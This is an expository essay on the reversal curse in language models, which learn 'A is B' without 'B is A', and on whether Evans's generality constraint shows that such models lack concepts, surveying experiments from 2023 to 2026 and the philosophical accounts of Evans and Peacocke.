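# The reversal curse and the generality constraint: do language models that learn "A is B" but not "B is A" have concepts?

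## What is at issue when a model learns a fact in only one direction?

A large language model that learned a fact from sentences in one order often cannot produce that fact in the other order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this failure its name. In the best-known case, from 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could say that the actor Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Cruise when asked for her son. Over a list of celebrities, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

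Someone who has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can ordinarily say, on hearing her name, who her son is. A natural explanation is that the person has a concept of Cruise and a concept of Pfeiffer, and can recall the fact starting from either. Gareth Evans's generality constraint, a principle in the philosophy of mind, seems to turn this explanation into a test of whether someone has concepts at all. The question is whether the reversal curse shows that language models fail the test.

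The Cruise example is flawed because texts refer to his mother by different names, and Berglund and colleagues conceded in an online discussion that they had not chosen it well. When they announced the paper, they also noted that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the Pfeiffer question under a different prompt. They expected more consistent failures with less famous people whose surname differs from the parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. A more serious problem with all real celebrities is that outsiders do not know which sentences about them were in a commercial model's training data, or in which order the names came. Researchers therefore also train models on facts about invented people, such as the composer Uriah Hawthorne and his *Abyssal Melodies*, so that they can control the order of every sentence.

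A forward question follows the order of the training sentence, and a reverse question goes against it. In "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the name and the description refer to the same person, so they can swap places. Cruise and Pfeiffer are different people, so reversing "Pfeiffer is the mother of Cruise" also means replacing "mother of" with its converse, "child of", which states the same relation from the other end. The reversal curse concerns facts that can be stated in both directions, and some sentences can't be. A white horse is a horse, but a horse need not be a white horse, so a model that does not reverse that sentence has made no mistake.

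### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units whose connections carry numbers, the weights. It does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each point in a text the model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, in the light of the tokens so far:

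P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable after the same text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give its highest probability to "be". An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. To write an answer, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

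When a model is trained on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to predict "Mary" from the words before it, which include the son's name and "mother". Training then adjusts the model to make "Mary" more probable after those words. The model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" unless some other text puts her name first. This does not yet explain why learning the first prediction fails to help with the second, since a learner might well pick up both from one sentence.

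Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much smaller sets of texts, such as examples of questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights through the same kind of small adjustments as pretraining. Researchers also use it in experiments. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on sentences about invented celebrities, then asked the models about those celebrities in both directions.

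Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A model that cannot look things up can therefore answer either from knowledge in the weights, which is whatever it can produce from training alone, or from in-context information, which someone has put into the prompt. The reversal curse nearly vanishes when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that if the prompt contains a sentence about an invented composer and then asks for the fact in the other order, even small models of the GPT-3 generation answer almost without error. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore treats reversal in the prompt as a separate problem and limits the curse to relations that the model learned in training and that the prompt does not restate.

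Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt but often cannot reverse one stored in their weights, so they do not simply lack the logic of "mother" and "child". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) treat the curse as one clear symptom of a wider contrast between how flexibly models use the prompt and how brittle their use of trained knowledge is.

The distinction between recalling a fact from the weights and using one in the context is somewhat less clear for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. The intermediate text comes from the weights, but once written, it serves as context for the rest of the model's output. A model asked the Pfeiffer question might list actors and their mothers until it reached the right pair. It would then have answered a reverse question by using the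 forward direction, which is a real success but a different one from producing the son's name immediately.

### What it is to have a concept

In this debate, a concept is an ability to think of a thing or a property, which its owner can exercise in many different thoughts. A person who has the concept of light can wonder whether the light in the hall is still on, hope for better light tomorrow, and think thoughts about light that nobody has ever suggested to them. A voice-controlled lamp that reliably switches on when someone says "light" can do none of this, and nobody supposes that it thinks about light.

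Some of what a language model learns looks more like the lamp. Millière and Buckner mention the disposition to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which a system could have without any further grasp of what cats are. But a model that learned by predicting tokens may have more than such dispositions. To infer that it doesn't, just because of how it was trained, is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy: mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. We have to investigate the trained model itself to find out whether it has anything like a concept.

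The philosopher Gareth Evans set out the generality constraint, his condition on concepts, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It says that anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G and that b is F, for every G and every b of which they have a concept. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot, and who has concepts of the bath and of being empty, can also think that the kettle is empty and that the bath is hot. Thinking, in this sense, includes grasping what it would be for the bath to be hot without believing that it is.

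A thinker with concepts of Cruise and Pfeiffer should be able to use the fact that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother whichever of the two comes up first. A language model that can name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son may therefore lack a concept of Pfeiffer. It can produce her name, but the name does not seem to give it a way of thinking about her.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, came close to this in a newsletter post on the 2023 result. He argued that real understanding of the world has to include both a's relation to b and b's relation to a. He traced the point to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think others with a related structure. For example, anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".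 Marcus wrote about understanding, not concepts. Connecting his complaint to Evans's constraint takes a separate argument, because the constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, while the Pfeiffer question tests which name a model can retrieve.

### Three readings of the failure

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks an ability or because something interfered with an ability it has. A right answer can also be misleading if the system reached it by a shortcut. The reversal curse could involve any of these, and there are three readings of it to consider.

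The harshest interpretation is that the models have no concepts. On this view, training has left them with one-way links from some strings of words to others, and the question about Cruise's mother happens to match one of those links. In the online discussion of the work by Berglund and colleagues, one participant compared the mechanism to a lookup table in which the entry from A to B is separate from any entry from B to A, so nobody should expect a model that learns one to learn the other as well.

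If this is right, the failures should extend well beyond reversal. A model without any concept of Pfeiffer should do badly on most new combinations of her name with other words, even with the relevant sentences in the prompt. Researchers can alter the training so that a model does answer reverse questions, and Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal states of such models. The states for the two directions of a fact lay far apart, as though the model had stored two separate entries with no "unified concept" behind them. This gives some support to the no-concepts reading, since it suggests that correct answers in both directions need not come from a common source. But the unified concept they looked for is a single representation of a fact, not a concept of a person, and they leave open that some more complicated (nonlinear) connection joins the two entries. Evidence that a model uses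 one representation of Pfeiffer to answer many different questions about her would count against the no-concepts reading.

Another reading is that the model has the fact, and whatever concepts the fact requires, but has stored it in a form that it can retrieve for only some questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Evidence that the model can produce the missing answer when given help that doesn't simply supply the fact would support this reading, and the paper reports some. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones (74% against 82.9%, among facts it demonstrably had stored), but the gap disappeared when it could choose from several answers and shrank when it could think first.

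However, a multiple-choice question puts the son's name in the prompt, so the model can recall his mother from his name and check whether she matches. Answering correctly shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but it is weaker evidence of a link from the mother to the son. If the model never produced the answer, even with options, thinking or a better cue, there would be little evidence left for the retrieval reading.

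On the remaining reading, people share the limit in part. Most people can recite the alphabet easily forwards but only with effort backwards, and psychologists have long found that recall is harder in the backward direction. In the online discussion, one guess from the authors' side was that people also learn in one direction, but seem not to because they rehearse. Someone learning Spanish, for example, repeats "casa, house, casa, house" and so practises both orders without noticing. If so, a failure to reverse cannot by itself show that a model lacks concepts, because people have concepts and fail in the same way.

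To test the shared-limit reading, researchers could teach people new facts in only one order, with no chance to rehearse them in the other, and then question them in both directions. Much worse performance in the reverse direction would favour the reading, and easy answers in both directions would count against it. The size of the gap matters as much as its existence. Berglund and colleagues discuss the human findings but know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one in their fine-tuned models, which did no better than chance in the reverse direction.

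The shared-limit reading and the retrieval reading can both be true, and each would support the other, because a limit that people share is more likely to lie in memory than in a lack of concepts. The no-concepts reading fits less easily with either, though someone could hold that people and models fail at the same task for different reasons. Marcus rejects the comparison with people outright. He points out that nobody would accept a calculator that was slow and inaccurate with awkward numbers just because people are, and that a computer should make the best use of the information it has. That is a fair standard for a tool, but it does not settle whether a thinker who falls short of it lacks the concepts.

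## What did the experiments find, and where does the failure stop?

The best evidence for the reversal curse comes from experiments with made-up facts about fictitious celebrities. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write the names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that nothing in a name hinted at its description. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate sentences. The researchers never tested the models on this last group, which they included only to show the models that such facts can appear in either order.

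Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases for each order in which it was presented, making 3,600 sentences. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 on them, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and then asked questions in wordings not used in training. When the question followed the training order, the largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 50.0% of the time. The second score was lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder with a description than with a name. When the question reversed the training order, the same model scored 0.1% on descriptions and 0.0% on names.

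Nothing the researchers tried made a difference. Smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way, and so did a model from Meta's Llama-1 family. In a larger version of the experiment, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 got 99.9% of names right when the description had come first in training, but scored zero in reverse.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, since a model that picked at random from the 30 correct names would be right about 3% of the time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, where they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model always preferred names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description in the question, and those names belong to other people. The zero therefore reflects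 this learned preference as well as the lack of a link to the right name.

To look for a weaker link that might not show in the answers, Berglund and colleagues compared probabilities. If training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" had done anything at all for the reverse direction, then on average the following should hold:

P(correct name | description) > P(random name | description)

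They ran this comparison twelve times, three times for each size of GPT-3, and never found a statistically significant difference. The correct names came out ahead in only one run, of the largest model, where their average log-probability was −10.87, compared with −11.15 for the random names, a difference well within the noise. With 30 names per run, the test could have missed a small effect. The random names also came from the fine-tuning data, and if the model had been trained to produce some of them after descriptions, the comparison was biased against the correct names. The test therefore found no sign of a link, but it did not prove that there was none.

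### Does the failure depend on names, or on fine-tuning?

Another of the 2023 experiments used instructions instead of facts about people. Each instruction told the model to give a certain answer to a certain question. In one version of the training data the instructions mentioned the question first, and in the other they mentioned the answer first. Each version had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to show the model how to carry out the instruction. The researchers tested Llama-1 models on the remaining 100 pairs.

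The models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably lucky guesses, made easier because the answers were related in meaning to the questions. Training on a thousand worked examples of the task did not help the models when the instruction had put the answer first. The order effect is evidently not limited to names and descriptions.

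Fine-tuning adds a few thousand sentences to a finished model, and these may not affect it in the same way as the trillions of words it originally learned from. Two other groups produced relevant evidence at about the same time. One of them, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), trained models from scratch on artificial data in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2, Knowledge Manipulation*. Berglund and colleagues report that these models failed completely to generalise in reverse. Since the models were trained from scratch, the failure can't be explained by a large body of earlier training interfering with the new facts. Artificial data are, however, far simpler than the web.

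Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked at pretraining itself. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's outputs would change if a particular text were added to its training data. For a prompt and its completion, such as a sentence about the first president of the United States that ends in "George Washington", they estimated which training texts had made the completion more probable. Texts that mentioned the two items in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than texts with the reverse order, which seemed to help only by making the completion more probable in general. Likewise, when a model translated from English into Mandarin, training examples that put the English first had much more influence than examples that put the Mandarin first.

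These models had up to 52 billion weights and were trained on real text, so the finding usefully complements the experiments with invented celebrities. However, influence functions for models this large rely on a series of approximations, and outsiders can't inspect the private models. The evidence is also indirect, since it indicates which texts shape a model's answers. From this we can predict that a model trained on a fact in only one order would fail in the other, but Grosse and colleagues did not withhold one order and test the result.

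### Real parents and their famous children

GPT-4's scores of 79% for naming a celebrity's parent and 33% for naming the celebrity from the parent illustrate the curse vividly, but they are weaker evidence than the zeros. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times per pair to name a child of the parent, because a parent may have several children and GPT-4 might correctly name the celebrity's sibling. They counted a success if the celebrity came up even once, so 33% is a generous score for the reverse direction.

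The two percentages cover different sets of cases. GPT-4 named the parent in 79% of all cases, and the researchers kept only those for the reverse test, so its forward score on them is 100% by construction. Choosing facts because a model answered one question about them correctly inflates its score on that question. Even if the researchers had asked for the parent again in other words, GPT-4 would probably have missed a few, and those misses would not have been evidence of a reversal curse.

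This selection can't fully explain the result, because Llama-1 models, which weren't used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Fine-tuning to follow instructions or withhold information about private individuals might have made GPT-4 reluctant to discuss someone's relatives, but the Llama-1 models had no such fine-tuning. The order of the names in the training data is unknown, though, and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name is also much rarer than her son's, so it may be a poor cue for recalling anything. The experiment shows that GPT-4 had very uneven access to real facts about families. It is reasonable to guess that training in one order caused this, and the experiments with invented people support that guess.

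### Reversal in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could reverse a fact stated in its prompt. They gave it three demonstrations of a reversal, followed by a sentence about an invented celebrity and a question in the other order. All four sizes of the model scored 100% in both orders, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them.

This control is not very demanding, because the model could find the description in the prompt's one relevant sentence and copy the name next to it. Lampinen and colleagues set a harder task by putting the entire training set of invented celebrities into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to pick out one person from a long list of similar sentences, and it still reversed the facts almost perfectly. When the same model was fine-tuned on the same sentences, it scored near zero. Since the information and the test questions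 were identical, the difference must lie in how the model took the information in.

Another of their tests required more than copying. The training sentences compared imaginary things, for example "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between the statements that glon are less dangerous than femp and that glon are more dangerous than femp. To choose correctly, it had to change "more" to "less" as well as swap the nouns. The model again did better with the sentences in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin than with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words interfere with the model's use of a long prompt. In a preliminary check, its performance on the celebrities also fell when they replaced the names with nonsense.

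The exchange of "more" for "less" matters because a model might also fail at reversal if it has not grasped which relation is the converse of which. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates the two possibilities in controlled experiments built on a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by labelled relations. It attributes reversal failures to the order of facts in the training data, not to a poor grasp of converses. When the training data contained facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. Order describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. One conjecture about the cause, from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), is that models represent concepts inconsistently and entangle them with one another.

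Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception in which fine-tuning alone produced some reversal. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". From this they wrote 2,200 short articles. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on an article saying that gruds are a type of abmes, then tested on whether abmes include gruds. Its accuracy on such questions was above chance but well below its accuracy with the articles in the prompt.

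The researchers attribute this to the rest of the hierarchy, which can support the reversed conclusion. Suppose a model has learned that birds include eagles and, from another sentence, that eagles have wings. When asked what eagles are, it can get from wings to birds by association, without reversing the original sentence. If this explanation is right, the zero scores for invented celebrities are an extreme case, because each celebrity has one description and no connection to anyone else, whereas most real facts are connected to many others that offer an indirect route. However, the finding comes from a single model, and nobody has shown that the model used an indirect route rather than a weak reverse link.

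### When the question contains the answer

Models can also do better on reverse questions when they can choose from a list of answers. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the invented celebrities. The models included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion weights. The researchers then asked each question twice, once without options and once with four options in the prompt, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They scored the answers given without options by how many words of the correct answer they contained. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

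| Order in training | Question asks for | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The models showed the reversal curse again when they had to answer without options. When given options, models that had learned the facts name first could pick the right name for a description about as well as the right description for a name. Models that had learned the facts description first did no better than chance in either direction, even though they did very well in the forward direction without options. For example, a model could correctly answer who composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked outright, but fail to choose Uriah Hawthorne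 from a list of four.

Lin and colleagues diagnosed the failure by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing an answer. Even when the question gave a description and asked for a name, the models began from one of the names in the options in over 70% of cases in every test, and often in more than 90%. This works well for facts learned name first, because the model can recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question. If the fact was learned description first, the model has to recall it in reverse, and it either fails to recall the fact or makes something up. For example, one Llama 2 model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but when given the options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

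The pattern in the table fits the view that the options let the model answer a reverse question by forward recall. The models tend to start from names, which would explain why the options help with name-first facts but not description-first ones. What the models write may not exactly match their internal processing, but Lin and colleagues found the same preference when they traced which words in the prompt affected the final answer. The researchers drew a stronger conclusion, taking the success with name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand the equivalence between A and B. But if the models were relying on that equivalence, the options should also help with description-first facts, because an equivalence holds in both directions.

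This is compatible with the result from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Lampinen and colleagues also scored the fine-tuned model on a choice between names, and it got nearly everything wrong, but their prompt contained only the description, not the options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of several names as a continuation, so it had no name to start from. Together, the two studies suggest that models succeed when the name is in the prompt, and that narrowing the choice to a few candidates is not enough.

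The same applies to the multiple-choice results for much newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that, when given answer options, none of the 13 models they tested did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones, and nine did better. But forward recall from each option would be enough to produce such scores.

### What newer models do

Those 13 models include GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which makes the study the broadest recent measurement of the curse. Its 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia. The answer to a forward question is the item the article mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is the item it mentions first. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each model answered every question eight times. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled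 in one direction if more than half of the answers were right for each of two wordings of the question.

When answering without thinking, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the reverse direction. GPT-5's gap was 9 percentage points, much smaller than the differences in the 2023 experiments. This doesn't show that GPT-5 has nearly overcome the curse, because the order of two names in one Wikipedia article is a poor guide to their order in the rest of the training data. A well-documented fact has probably appeared in both orders in dozens of places, so a model can answer questions about it in either direction without being able to reverse anything.

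This study also has a selection effect like the one in the celebrity test. The researchers looked only at facts that a model had demonstrably stored, which they checked by giving it the article up to the missing item and having it supply that item. The missing item is the answer to the forward question, so the check favours facts that the model can recall forwards. In this case the researchers repeated the analysis without the filter, and reverse questions were still substantially harder.

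The training text of larger models will include more facts in both orders, but it may never include all of them in both. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the reversal curse as a representative weakness. It cites an argument that scale alone cannot solve the problem because of Zipf's law, the statistical pattern in which a few words or names account for a large share of all mentions while most occur very rarely. A person whose name appears in only three sentences on the web may well be named first in all three.

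With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, leaving a gap of only 2 points. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored, rather than work out new ones. In models specially trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20% of facts they had not stored. Thinking did not close the gap between forward and reverse questions in the smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to.

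*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tests whether learning to reason before answering helps a model with reversals. It uses the invented celebrities, so the researchers controlled the training sentences. An ordinary fine-tuned model failed at the reversals even with many attempts at each. A model trained to write out intermediate steps did measurably better, but still worse than a model that had the facts in its prompt. The paper describes reversal from the weights alone as a persistent challenge even with reasoning. This result is much worse than GPT-5's gap of 2 points, most likely because the invented facts had never appeared in the other order.

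### How thinking and search can hide the failure

When the model reasoned successfully in that experiment, it used the forward direction, much like listing actors and their mothers to find Pfeiffer's son. It recalled the description that belonged to a name and stopped when the description matched the question. Someone who saw only the final answer would think the model had reversed the fact, but the link in its weights may still run only one way.

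This method only works if the model can come up with the right name by some other means. With a few dozen invented celebrities, it can go through them all. Tom Cruise would appear early on any list of famous actors, so the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is not much harder. But a model can't go through everyone, and for an obscure person the search would probably end before it reached the right name. Researchers could test whether a model relies on listing names by enlarging the pool of candidates while keeping everything else the same. If it does, it should get worse, whereas a model with a direct link from the description to the name should be largely unaffected.

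In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two ways that thinking helps with simple factual questions besides going through candidates, though they did not separate forward questions from reverse ones. First, the model can apparently use the extra computation even when the text has no relevant content. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without any reasoning to 26.2%. Second, recalling related facts makes the right one easier to reach, but a model that invents a related fact along the way is more likely to end with a wrong answer.

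If the same mechanisms operate in reverse questions, a model might think about the parent, recall something about her life or family, and then produce the child's name easily. It is hard to say whether the model would then have overcome the curse or only shown that it has a reverse link too weak to work without thinking. A model that still fails after thinking may have reasoned in an unhelpful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best retrieves their own knowledge. It tested four such models on trivia and other factual questions, with and without an explicit request to think step by step, which makes no difference in mathematics or coding. The results showed room for improvement through further training. So a model's success or failure after thinking does not reliably show which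 links are in its weights.

Search hides the failure more simply. If someone asks a chatbot with web access who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, the chatbot can search for her name and add the text of a page about her to the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt almost without error. The user gets the right answer, though the model's weights haven't changed.

To find out whether the newest systems still have the curse, researchers would need to fine-tune one on invented facts stated in a single order, then question it with search and thinking switched off. There seems to be no published test like this on the strongest commercial models of 2026. The smaller gaps seen since 2023 could come from models reversing facts better, from training data that contain more facts in both orders, or from better ways of reaching an answer by the forward route.

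## What does the generality constraint require?

Evans introduced the generality constraint in chapter 4 of *The Varieties of Reference*, while asking what it takes to think about a particular thing. He began from the fact that thoughts overlap. Thinking that John is happy is partly like thinking that Harry is happy, since both thoughts are about being happy, and partly like thinking that John is sad, since both are about John. His constraint is that someone who can think that a is F must also have the "conceptual resources" to entertain the thought that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception.

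This wording varies only the predicate, but the constraint also covers thoughts that vary the subject and keep the predicate fixed, such as b is F and c is F. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans's official statement leaves this half out, although he clearly intended it. In a footnote he describes the thought that a is F as lying where two series of thoughts cross, one about a and the other about being F.

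Suppose someone has concepts of three people, Nadia, Omar and Pia, and of being tired, late and left-handed. The two series are then a row and a column of a grid.

| | Tired | Late | Left-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Nadia is tired | Nadia is late | Nadia is left-handed |
| Omar | Omar is tired | Omar is late | Omar is left-handed |
| Pia | Pia is tired | Pia is late | Pia is left-handed |

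If this person can think that Nadia is tired, the first half of the constraint gives the rest of the top row and the second half gives the rest of the left column. Applying either half again to the new thoughts fills in the remaining four cells. Six concepts therefore yield nine thoughts. In general, m concepts of things and n concepts of properties yield m × n thoughts, so a hundred of each yield ten thousand.

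For Evans, entertaining one of these thoughts means knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. Someone can know what it would be for Pia to be left-handed without knowing which hand she writes with. Clapp and Duhau list other possible readings. A more demanding one would require the thinker to be able to check whether the thought is true, and a less demanding one would only require the thinker to recognise it as the sort of thing that could be true.

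### Relations between two things

Many thoughts relate one thing to another. Take the thought that Nadia is Omar's teacher, which has the form aRb. Someone who can think this should also be able to think that Omar is Nadia's teacher, which has the form bRa. The constraint as stated for single predicates replaces one concept at a time, so it takes more than one step to get there:

aRb → bRb → bRa

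The middle step is the thought that Omar is his own teacher. That one is harmless, but for a relation such as "is the mother of", a reader may doubt whether anyone can really think that a person is her own mother. A third person avoids the problem:

aRb → cRb → cRa → bRa

Here the thinker goes from the thought that Nadia teaches Omar to the thought that Pia teaches Omar, then that Pia teaches Nadia, and finally that Omar teaches Nadia. Each step changes only one name.

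The thought that Omar is Nadia's teacher differs from the one we started with, and may well be false. The thought that Omar is Nadia's pupil describes the original fact using the converse relation. The constraint covers this thought too, if the thinker has the concept of a pupil. In the next section, we ask whether a language model that fails to reverse a fact cannot have either thought.

### One ability behind many thoughts

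Evans explains the constraint by saying that thoughts have structure. Grzankowski (2022) reports in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* that Evans preferred to describe a thought as a complex of abilities exercised together, rather than as a series of separate elements like the words in a sentence. Someone who thinks that Nadia is tired exercises an ability to think of Nadia and an ability to think of something as tired. When the same person thinks that Nadia is late, they exercise the first ability again. A thinker who can combine it with the ability to think of something as late does not need to separately acquire the thought that Nadia is late.

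Some representations do not satisfy the generality constraint. The brain locates a sound partly by using the short delay between its arrival at each ear. To describe this computation, we may have to say that the brain represents the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. But Evans noted that this does not commit us to saying that the brain can also represent the speed of light, or the distance between any other two things. The brain uses each quantity only to locate sounds.

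Evans also proposed a reason why someone who can think of Nadia should be able to think so many different things about her. In his terms, knowing what it would be for "a is F" to be true results from two pieces of knowledge, an Idea of the object and a concept of the property. As Lievers reconstructs the argument in *The Structure of Thoughts*, to think about an object we must be able to identify it, and to identify it again later, which means conceiving of it as something that goes on existing when nobody perceives it. An Idea of an object belongs to a conception of a world of such objects, each of which differs from all the others in some fundamental way. Two identical mugs on a shelf, for example, might differ in the place each occupies at a given time. Someone who thinks of a mug in this way has singled it out without relying on any fact about its colour or contents, and can then think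 of it as cracked, full or borrowed.

Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, points out a tension in Evans's book. Evans makes it intellectually demanding to acquire an adequate Idea of an individual, but he agrees that people easily pick up a proper name and use it to refer to its bearer. If picking up a name is enough to let someone think about the bearer, then thinking about individuals can't be as demanding as Evans supposed. The generality constraint could survive this objection, since even an easily acquired ability may be usable in many different thoughts.

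The generality constraint combines two claims. The closure claim is that a thinker who can think some of the thoughts in the grid can think the others as well. The explanatory claim is that a single ability to think of Nadia underlies all the thoughts in her row.

A thinker could satisfy the closure claim without the explanatory one. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to build such a mind would be to list the four sentences without breaking them into parts. The list would be complete, but nothing about it would explain why, since a list of only three of the sentences would be just as easy to build.

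Learning and forgetting might show whether our thinker's nine thoughts are stored separately or draw on shared abilities. If the thoughts are stored separately and the thinker meets a fourth person, Quentin, they will need three lessons before they can think of him as tired, late and left-handed. If the thoughts draw on shared abilities, the thinker need only acquire the ability to think of Quentin. An injury could also remove one separately stored thought and leave the rest intact, whereas losing the ability to think of Nadia would remove all three thoughts about her.

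Shared parts do not guarantee closure either. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor championed, thinking consists of processing sentences in the head that are built from reusable parts. Grzankowski argues that a mind could contain these parts without being able to combine them in every permissible way. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe how to construct such a system, with a grammar that allows the symbol for Ann only in the first position and the symbols for Bill and Claire only in later ones. It could represent Ann introducing Bill to Claire, but not Bill introducing Ann to anyone. Evans's explanation therefore requires both concepts and a general ability to combine them.

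### Peacocke's account of why the constraint holds

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke accepted the constraint but rejected Evans's justification because he thought it relied on a questionable theory of what makes objects the same or different. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he offered a justification that applies equally to thoughts about people, numbers and moments in time. It starts from the idea that to have a concept is to know what it is for something to be the concept's semantic value. A concept's semantic value is the item it contributes to determining whether a thought is true or false. For example, the semantic value of the concept of Nadia is Nadia herself.

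Lievers sets out the argument in detail. Suppose a thinker can think Fa and has the concept b. Because they can think Fa, they know what it is for an arbitrary object to be F, and they understand that combining F with a concept of an object gives a thought that is true if the object is F. Because they have the concept b, they know what it is for an object to be the one that b picks out. So they know what it would be for Fb to be true: the object that b picks out would have to be F. The same reasoning works for Ga.

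The argument depends on the word "arbitrary". If someone could know what it is for Nadia to be tired without knowing what it is for anyone else to be tired, Peacocke's conclusion would not follow. He rules this out by treating such a person as lacking the concept of being tired. Grzankowski replies that possessing a single concept need not require so much, because a separate general ability to combine concepts would give the same result. He also notes that theories of this type accept generality as a fact about thought and posit a mechanism that accommodates it, rather than deriving it from something more basic.

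Lievers objects that Peacocke's argument is too abstract because it does not explain how anyone comes to know what it is for an object to be the semantic value of a concept. When Peacocke does address this, he relies on cases in which people perceive the object in front of them. Lievers would rather begin with perception and a world that already consists of objects that have properties. But Peacocke was asking what follows from having concepts, and he can answer that without explaining how people acquire them.

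### Systematicity and inference

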